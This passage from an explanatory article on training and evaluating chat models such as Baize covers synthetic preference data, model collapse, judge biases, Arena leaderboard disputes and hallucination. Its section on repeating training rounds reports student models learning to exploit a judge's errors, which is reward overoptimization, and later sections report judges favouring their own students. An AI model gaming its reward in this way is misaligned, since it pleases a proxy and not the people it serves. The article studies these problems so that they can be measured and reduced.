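| DPO in Zephyr | Other models | GPT-4 | One of the three enters the pair |
| Self-rewarding | The student | The student | The lowest enters the pair |

### Who should judge

Model judgements cost so much less than human ones that comparing equal numbers of examples can be misleading. In November 2026, *Human or Synthetic?* compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. The researchers estimated that human labels cost $1.30 per pair. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for general helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, including the cost of the text itself.

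An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the synthetic conversations and two candidate answers to each. Qwen3 32B compared the two answers 32 times, with their order randomized to reduce position bias, and the majority vote decided which answer was better. Those votes account for almost 99% of the cost of the helpfulness data. Fewer votes would make the pairs much cheaper still, but the labels would be noisier.

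The researchers trained Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each kind of data, using SFT followed by DPO. Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that the win rates levelled off, and Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level. Over the same range, the share of Olmo's answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. This share is easy to measure, so a sudden rise is a useful warning to run a full evaluation.

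For $1,000, a developer gets about 98,000 synthetic pairs for helpfulness but only 769 human ones. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, which paid for 10,000 examples. At that point, it beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarization, it was still worse for all three models. A small amount of human data could also make a model worse. Qwen's summarization win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 examples, and recovered only after about 6,000.

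Mixing synthetic and human data brought no gain. On summarization, Llama reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures. In every mixture, 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a few human labels on carefully chosen cases.

Results also depended on the source of the human data. Training on HelpSteer3, in which annotators compare assistants' answers under written guidelines, gave steadily better results as the budget grew. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse. A comment may score well because it is funny or was posted early, not because it is helpful, and few comments read like an assistant's reply.

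Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task to check gpt-oss-20b, the judge that measured the win rates. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, though 50 comparisons leave a wide margin of error. The researchers did not run this check on Qwen3 32B, which chose the training data. Its individual votes matched its own majority about 90% of the time, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

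For a project of Baize's size, it makes sense to use a model as the judge and people mainly to check it. The wording of the judge's instructions deserves as much care as the choice of model. Yuan and colleagues' SFT model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with one scoring prompt and 26.6% with another.

### Repeating the rounds

A second round starts from a better model, so the same selection method can find better answers. But each round also trains the model on more of its own output. Since 2023, researchers have warned of model collapse, in which successive models lose quality and variety as each trains on the previous model's output.

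Suppose a program estimates the average and spread of people's heights from 100 measurements, generates 100 artificial heights from that estimate, and makes its next estimate from those alone. Each estimate contains a small random error, which carries over into the next round. Over many rounds the spread tends to shrink, and very tall and very short people disappear from the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that such damage is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data. The guaranteed minimum damage at first grows with the square of the number of rounds, and larger samples delay it. A few rounds on tens of thousands of examples may therefore do no visible harm.

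*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) attributes collapse to discarding the original data. In its experiments, collapse does not occur when each new model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a range of statistical models. Each round's errors have less weight as the dataset grows. The error added in round *k* is proportional to 1/*k*², and these terms sum to π²/6 over all rounds, so the total error levels off at about 1.64 times the error from the real data alone.

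Researchers disagree about whether keeping the original data prevents collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that harm persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) disputes the broader conclusion, because models can avoid collapse when data accumulates, even though the real share falls towards zero. Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A mixture can be worse than the same amount of real data without getting steadily worse from round to round. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models collapse even when the original data is kept.

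Most of this theory concerns unselected output. In SDF and RAFT, a judge adds outside information in every round, and the prompts can come from real people. Dong and colleagues found that after RAFT's many rounds, the student's wording was slightly more varied than before when it sampled at a temperature of 1, but less varied at 0.7. The evidence gives little reason to expect collapse in a few rounds of chat training, though it suggests mixing in the original dialogues and sampling at a high enough temperature.

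Over-optimizing against the judge is the more immediate danger. A judge only approximates what people want, and the more the student is trained to raise the judge's score, the more it gains from the judge's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by comparing a proxy reward model, used for training, with a "gold" reward model that represented human preferences. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell.

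Repeated rounds reach that point sooner than one might expect. The best of four answers, each already the best of four, is the best of sixteen. If the student learned perfectly and the judge never changed, five rounds of picking the best of four would be equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 answers, a shift of 5.9 nats. Ten rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of about a million. Real students learn less from each round, but the pressure to exploit the judge's weaknesses still multiplies.

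DPO has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO's win rates also rise and then fall as the student moves away from the reference model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent this and may have made it worse, so length is not the only weakness that students exploit. More training data for the judge helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the turning point depends on the number of comparisons used to train the judge, so a judge trained on few comparisons supports only a small shift from the reference model.

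Developers can also improve the judge as the student improves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes meta-rewarding, in which the model writes answers, judges them, and then judges those judgements. DPO then trains both its answers and its judging. This addresses the problem of a judge that stops improving, but the model may have the same blind spots in all three roles. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward is the probability the model already assigns to its answer. Such a reward can only make the model more confident in what it tends to write, including its errors.

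An outside check is therefore worth the expense. A developer can set aside a few hundred prompts before the first round and, after each round, have people compare the new answers with the previous round's. When people no longer prefer the new answers, training should stop, even if the judge's scores are still rising. Some of these prompts can test refusals and social bias, which may also change from round to round.

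## Comparing the finished models

Developers usually compare chat models by having another language model judge which gives better answers. To evaluate Baize v2, Xu and colleagues used the test LMSYS had devised for Vicuna, a set of 80 handwritten prompts in nine categories. GPT-4 scored two answers to each prompt, one from ChatGPT and one from the model under test. The researchers then compared the open models by how close their scores came to ChatGPT's. On this measure, Baize v2 7B beat Vicuna 7B, the 13B versions were about level, and Baize was well ahead of Alpaca.

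ChatGPT's answer always came first in the comparisons that GPT-4 scored. Xu and colleagues knew that GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but they kept this order to be consistent with Vicuna's results. The order probably lowered every open model's score relative to ChatGPT's. It may not have changed the ranking among the open models, since their answers all came second.

GPT-4's preference for longer answers is a bigger problem, because the models' answers differed in length. Baize's standard prompt included an instruction always to answer "in as much detail as possible". SDF also trained Baize v2 on answers that ChatGPT had picked partly for their level of detail, using criteria adapted from the same Vicuna test used to evaluate it.

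### How much 80 prompts can show

Even an unbiased judge gives an uncertain result, because another set of prompts would have produced a different one. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A win rate of 50% on 80 prompts has a 95% margin of error of 11 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 39% to 61%. On 2,048 prompts, the margin is about 2 points.

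The last column below shows how often a test would detect a modest advantage, here a true win rate of 55%. An advantage counts as detected when the observed win rate exceeds 50% by more than the margin.

| Prompts | Example | Margin at 50% | Chance of detecting a true 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | Vicuna test | ±11.0 points | 14% |
| 500 | Arena-Hard | ±4.4 points | 61% |
| 805 | AlpacaEval 2 | ±3.5 points | 81% |
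| 2,048 | A larger custom set | ±2.2 points | Over 99% |

With 80 prompts, a developer would miss such an advantage six times out of seven. GPT-4's scores in the Vicuna test carry a little more information than plain wins and losses, but not enough to make up for so few prompts. The margin of error also grows when a researcher compares two models by their win rates against ChatGPT. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is 1.4 times as large, or about 15 points for 80 prompts. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces it somewhat.

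Using more prompts reduces only this random error. If a judge's preference for long answers adds eight points to a model's win rate, it will still add eight points on 10,000 prompts, and the smaller margin of error will make the inflated win rate look more certain.

### Rankings that change with the test

Ding and colleagues tested the same families of models in 2023 and got a different ranking. They had ChatGPT score each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, on the Vicuna prompts and about 300 more questions that GPT-4 had written. Vicuna averaged 8.961, Alpaca 8.597 and Baize 8.566. The Alpaca model had 7 billion parameters, and the other two had 13 billion.

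| Part of the test | Alpaca 7B | Baize 13B | Vicuna 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna prompts | 8.05 | 8.36 | 8.63 |
| Reasoning | 7.80 | 8.57 | 9.10 |
| Physics | 8.60 | 8.83 | 9.00 |
| Mathematics | 9.10 | 8.50 | 9.10 |
| Easy common sense | 9.50 | 9.03 | 9.53 |
| Writing | 8.16 | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| All questions | 8.60 | 8.57 | 8.96 |

Alpaca's lead over Baize is only 0.03 points. Scores varied so widely between questions that the margin of error on that difference is about 0.16, so the two models tied. Vicuna's 0.4-point lead over Baize is well outside the margin. On the Vicuna prompts alone, Baize still beat Alpaca, as Xu and colleagues had found. Much of the disagreement over Alpaca therefore comes from the extra questions, where Baize did worse at mathematics, writing and easy facts. If Ding and colleagues used Baize v1, its short answers may also have lowered its scores.

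The judge's instructions could matter too. Ding and colleagues write that they designed their comparison prompt to put correctness above informativeness, but the prompt they print lists quality, helpfulness, level of detail and harmlessness, not correctness. They also found that their own model's style changed a great deal when its system prompt called for a "helpful and detailed" response. Asked who painted the Mona Lisa, the model answered in one sentence without that prompt, but added the dates, the sitter's name and the museum when given it. Both answers were correct, so a judge that rewards detail could rank the same model differently depending on the model's system prompt.

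Hugging Face's leaderboard avoided judges altogether by averaging scores on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | LLaMA-13B | Alpaca-13B | Vicuna-13B | Baize v2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | 50.8 | 51.9 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| MMLU | 37.7 | 37.6 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.9 | 39.6 | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| Average | 51.8 | 51.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

Baize came first, only 0.1 points ahead of Vicuna. Both beat LLaMA entirely because of their TruthfulQA scores. On the other three tests, LLaMA, the base model without fine-tuning, had the highest average at 55.8, followed by Alpaca at 55.7, Baize at 55.6 and Vicuna at 55.0.

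These tests measure little of a model's ability to hold a conversation. The ARC prompt included 25 solved examples, enough to show a base model what to do. LLaMA could therefore match Baize on science questions even though it would make a poor chatbot. Multiple-choice scores can help check whether chat training has damaged skills the model already had, but they can't replace a comparison of the answers models write.

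### Correcting for order and length

The simplest remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Suppose two models are equally good, and a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. A model whose answers always came second would win 40% of the comparisons. Averaging the two orders gives the correct 50%. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, developers can count that pair as a tie.

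Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judge calls, and it can't produce a reliable verdict when the judge has no consistent preference. If half of the verdicts flip, half of the pairs provide no information about quality, so the share of flips is worth reporting alongside the win rate.

Ding and colleagues randomized the order of the answers for each question, which needs only one call. Position bias then cancels out on average but adds some noise. They also told ChatGPT not to let the order affect its judgement. This instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't replace controlling the order.

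Repeated votes help when a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair of answers in the same order. If a judge prefers model A 80% of the time on half of 80 prompts and 20% of the time on the other half, one vote per prompt gives a margin of error of 11 points. Averaging five votes per prompt reduces it to 7.7 points, and even unlimited votes would reduce it only to 6.6, because the judge's preference still varies from prompt to prompt. After a few votes per prompt, the money is usually better spent on new prompts. Repeated votes also don't correct a judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers.

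AlpacaEval 2 addresses length directly. After the judge has compared a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, a statistical model estimates how it would have voted if the two answers had been equally long. In simplified form, it fits

log-odds of winning = *a* + *b* × *d*

where *d* is the difference in length, *b* is the effect of length on the judge, and *a* is what remains. The length-controlled win rate sets *d* to zero. If *a* is 0 and a model's long answers typically add 0.4 to the log-odds, its raw win rate is about 60%, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

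This adjustment removes an easy way to gain points. It doesn't distinguish padding from extra sentences the user needed, and it doesn't correct for headings, bullet points or a confident tone.

### Judges that favour their own students

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This matters especially for models trained on self-chat, because one model often serves as both teacher and judge.

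In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a student model's score rises when the judge is related to the teacher model that generated its training data. They had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the resulting students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

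To score the bias between two teachers, the researchers compared the win rate each teacher gave its own student with the average of the win rates both teachers gave that student. They expressed the excess as a percentage of that average, then averaged the results for the two students. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average.

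For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good, this would mean each teacher gave its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other teacher's student 38%. With Qwen students, the score was 27.9%. Llama and Gemini also favoured their own students, with scores of 16.4% for Mistral students and 21.9% for Qwen students. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such bias (−0.1% and 1.7%), possibly because they have similar preferences.

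The bias grew weaker as the relationship between teacher and judge became more distant.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The bias also depended on the training method. When the teacher only chose the better of two answers for DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Small students benefited from the bias more than large ones. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur most often, such as format. The bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on subjective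 requests such as writing.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. The judges seem to have favored their students for answering in a familiar way. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers while preserving the meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with the characteristic style removed, and to 9.8% with the formatting removed.

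*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how judges rank their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges rank the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much as their own, and removing the written scoring guide made no difference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also reports self-preference, and some preference within families, in models that judge text about images.

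Some earlier studies probably exaggerated models' bias towards their own answers. A model that writes better answers than its rival should prefer its own, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements didn't separate this legitimate preference from bias. The comparison with outside judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* largely avoids this error because the quality of the answer stays the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also treats adjusting for quality as central, and cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other families.

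ChatGPT generated Baize's training dialogues and ranked the answers for SDF, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the final test. Any bias towards ChatGPT's style should largely cancel when comparing Baize with Vicuna, since both were trained on ChatGPT's output, but it wouldn't cancel in a comparison with a model trained on human writing. In the test by Ding and colleagues, with ChatGPT as judge, two of the three lowest-scoring models were Dolly and OpenAssistant, which were trained on human-written conversations. Ding and colleagues attribute these models' low scores to their weaker base model, Pythia. That is probably part of the reason, but bias in the judging may also have contributed.

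Li, Sun and colleagues also measured GPT-4's bias towards student models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, using comparisons that people had already judged. GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 points. Warning GPT-4 about the bias did not help (18.3), but asking it to reason step by step helped slightly (15.6). Adjusting its scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the difference to 7.3, though using an unrelated judge is simpler.

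### Isolating multi-turn ability

The Vicuna prompts and AlpacaEval test single answers. MT-Bench, also from LMSYS, added a follow-up to each of 80 questions. Graf and colleagues say that MT-Bench and similar tests are becoming saturated, meaning that strong models score so close to the maximum that they are hard to tell apart. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost track of the conversation or been unable to answer the question at all.

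For TurnWiseEval, Graf and colleagues compared answers to the same question with and without an earlier conversation. They took each final question from AlpacaEval and put up to seven related questions before it. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks for a commentator's description of the last seconds of a championship game. The second request makes sense by itself, so the model can also answer it without the earlier conversation.

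GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the earlier assistant turns, so every model continued from the same history and no model could lower its score through mistakes in earlier turns. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out a real difficulty of long conversations, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Replacing the earlier turns with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the scores of six Olmo models by at most two points.

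GPT-4.1 compared each model's final conversational answer with two answers to the question alone, one from GPT-4 Turbo and one from the model itself. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo was adjusted for length. In the other comparison, 50% means the model answered as well in conversation as it did when given the question alone.

| Model | End of conversation, against GPT-4 Turbo | Single question, against GPT-4 Turbo | End of conversation, against own single answer |
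| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 36.8 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 52.4 | 60.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.9 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 16.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 83.5 | 88.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 |

Larger and more capable models still gave worse answers with the conversation than without it. The larger Olmo model gave much better answers than the smaller one, but its quality fell more when it was given the conversation. GPT-5 Chat won most of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, yet its answers without the conversation beat its answers with it 60% of the time. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen3 8B did better with the conversation.

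The two measures sometimes disagree. At the end of a conversation, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better against GPT-4 Turbo but clearly worse against its own answer. This may be because the second comparison used a plain win rate, not adjusted for length. A model may answer more briefly after seven related questions because it has less left to explain, and a judge that favors long answers would penalize it. Reporting the average lengths of both kinds of answer would help to settle this.

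The choice of GPT-4.1 as judge is another weakness, because it wrote some of the answers in both Olmo 3's training data and the extra conversations that Graf and colleagues used for SFT. Part of Olmo's improvement against GPT-4 Turbo after that training could therefore be preference leakage. The comparison of a model with itself is less exposed to this bias because both answers come from the same student.

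### Public voting and its critics

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses votes from the public instead of a judge model. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which lets it compare even models that were never paired, and reports the results on a scale like that of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%. LMArena (2025), the site's operator, had collected over three million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025.

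New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't simply memorize the test. Voters also judge answers to requests they wrote themselves. But style can sway them, and ordinary readers often miss factual errors.

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's weekly Chinese report on Arena, ranked Claude Fable 5 first in early September 2026 with 1,507 points (±5). Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 (±4), based on 72,099 votes. A two-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.3%, and the report rightly treats differences this small as ties.

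*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules gave large companies an advantage. The researchers examined two million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

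Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average.

To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

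LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena is right that a 17-point difference is unsurprising when each score has a margin of about 20, but the example also shows that a model's exact rank means little after a modest number of votes.

The two sides disagree more seriously about how much private testing can raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the variation between versions arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the gain. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A simple calculation for 50 equally good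 models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

Luck is only part of the advantage, however. The versions a company tests also really do differ, and private testing helps it find the one that Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this a real improvement, since a benchmark should help people find good models. Singh and colleagues worry that such a model may be better only at pleasing these voters. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but they won't correct the score of a model tailored to the site.

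Companies can also train on the prompts that Arena sends to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, replacing 70% of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answers that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions with a model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain from human voters. That objection is fair, but the model did become much better at Arena's kind of prompt while improving little on other kinds of test.

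Another part of the dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena accuses the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own count is 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open models. Including open-weight models raises the researchers' estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's count.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private score, limit each company to about three private versions at a time, and retire open and closed models at equal rates. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. LMArena said that anyone could test several versions under a policy published in March 2024. It promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said it would label a released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

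This does not reveal the discarded scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had criticized LMArena's first replies for not addressing that issue. He argued that the unpublished scores would also have shown how well a company was doing at building useful models. Arena's financial incentives have grown since then. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. This could be a conflict of interest if the buyers are companies whose models Arena ranks.

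### A protocol for a small project

Good judge models still make many mistakes on chat. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, tested judges against reference labels on the RM-Bench benchmark. The best judge they trained was right on 95.6% of mathematics pairs but only 80.5% of chat pairs. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, was right on 79.9% of chat pairs. Newer models may do better, but that would need to be checked.

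Random mistakes make models look more alike. If a judge is right with probability *a* and the true win rate is *w*, the observed win rate is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)

With a judge that is right 80% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and 55% appears as 53%. Smaller differences take more prompts to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires about 780 prompts with a perfect judge and about 2,200 with this one.

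For a model like Baize, the following procedure would avoid most of the problems above.

1. Collect about 2,000 real user requests, remove any that resemble the training data, and fix the set before looking at results. Put an earlier conversation before some of them, with the same history for every model, and report these separately.

2. Run all models with the same system prompt, length limit and sampling settings. Otherwise, an instruction to give detailed answers could decide the result.

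3. Compare the new model directly with its closest rival, and with its own version before the latest round of training. Win rates against a common opponent give a less precise comparison.

4. Use two or three judges from different families, leaving out the families of the teacher and of any model that selected training data. Report each judge's result, since an average would hide a judge that strongly favours one side.

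5. Have each judge see both orders, and count a changed verdict as a tie. For 2,000 prompts and three judges, this takes 12,000 calls. At 1,500 tokens each, the input would cost about $180 even at Claude Fable 5's listed price of $10 per million tokens, and far less with a cheaper judge.

6. Report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length of each model's answers. Calculate the margin of error from the number of prompts. The 12,000 verdicts are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the margin far too small.

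7. Have two people compare the answers to 200 randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. If a judge agrees with them 80% of the time, this sample fixes its agreement to within about 5.5 points. Check the direction of its mistakes as well as their number, because a judge that mostly errs in favour of the new model has inflated its win rate. People also disagree with each other, so their own agreement rate belongs beside the judge's.

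## Factual errors

A person comparing two answers can easily miss a false statement in the better-written one, so a chat model can win many comparisons and still be unreliable. Researchers usually use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. In a model trained on self-chat, hallucinations can come from the base model, the teacher, the fine-tuning itself or the judge.

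The base model may never have seen a fact, or may have seen only an outdated version. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows two models giving wrong details about Qwen-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released in June and December 2024. Chat models often answer such questions when they should decline. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a reasoning teacher declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended.

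The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write trivia questions and answers for training. One of the ten sample questions they used as a guide gave 1988 as the last year the Los Angeles Dodgers won the World Series, although the team had won again in 2020.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to assert things it doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a base model where a place called Benedict was, and it guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The expected answer was Hubbard County. Training on that answer may teach the model the fact, but it may also teach it to name a specific place whenever it is unsure.

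A judge that rewards confident detail can make this worse. For SDF, ChatGPT chose Baize's training answers partly for their level of detail. Xu and colleagues print Baize v2 7B's explanation of a pun about whiteboards being "re-markable", in which the model wrongly states that "remarkable" can also mean "able to be erased or rubbed out". This error may have another cause, but a judge that selects for detail could well rank an invented definition above a plainer explanation.

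### The 2023 imitation study

Alpaca and Vicuna had led many people to believe that open models could catch up with ChatGPT by imitating it. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues collected about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on amounts of this text ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

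About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. The raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it suggests the model was about as good as ChatGPT rather than better. If two equally good models tied on 40% of prompts, each would be equal or better on 70%. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

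Training on more of the conversations did not, however, improve the models' scores on tests with known answers. These tests were MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
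| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic trivia questions | 22 | 27 |

For the last row, ChatGPT wrote questions and short answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one narrow ability is far more feasible than imitating everything ChatGPT can do.

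Some of that gain probably comes from the format of the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a full sentence containing the right name would fail. The conversations trained the models to write at length, while the trivia set trained them to answer in a few words. Six thousand questions can't have covered most of the facts in the test, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they used. Because of the exact-match scoring, the drop from 20 to 15 may also overstate how much LLaMA 13B forgot.

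Using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, so the researchers advised open-model developers to work on better base models. However, they had tried only supervised fine-tuning, and they noted that using ChatGPT for feedback might give better results.

### Why style transfers more easily than knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues also measured how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. They used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit.

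| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

A style consists of a few habits that recur in thousands of examples, so training keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. The base model can already write lists and confident sentences, so fine-tuning only has to make them more likely. A fact, however, may appear in just one example, and learning one person's birthplace doesn't help the model learn anyone else's. The imitation data was also roughly a thousand times smaller than the text used to train a base model, which is where ChatGPT would have learned most of its facts.

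Factual errors can be hard to detect. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, their best model copied the structure of ChatGPT's mostly correct answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was entirely wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had to look up every item to notice.

### What later distillation transferred

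Since 2025, distillation has transferred real problem-solving ability. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reinforcement learning, on 1.2 million examples in which a teacher model, QwQ-32B, had written out its reasoning before each answer.

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, recent problems (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
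| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and beat a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

The amount of training data matters, especially for small student models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares models trained on about 1,000 selected examples with DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained on far more. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on the smaller set scored 10% on AIME, and DeepSeek's scored 37%. At 32 billion, both scored about 60% on GPQA, but DeepSeek's model was still far ahead on AIME. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), performance on tasks that need both knowledge and reasoning was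 still rising at 500,000 examples.

A stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better student models on answers from QwQ-32B than on answers from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the same tests. They also tried many ways of removing wrong answers from the training data, and none helped significantly. Unlike a false date, a flawed solution may still demonstrate useful steps.

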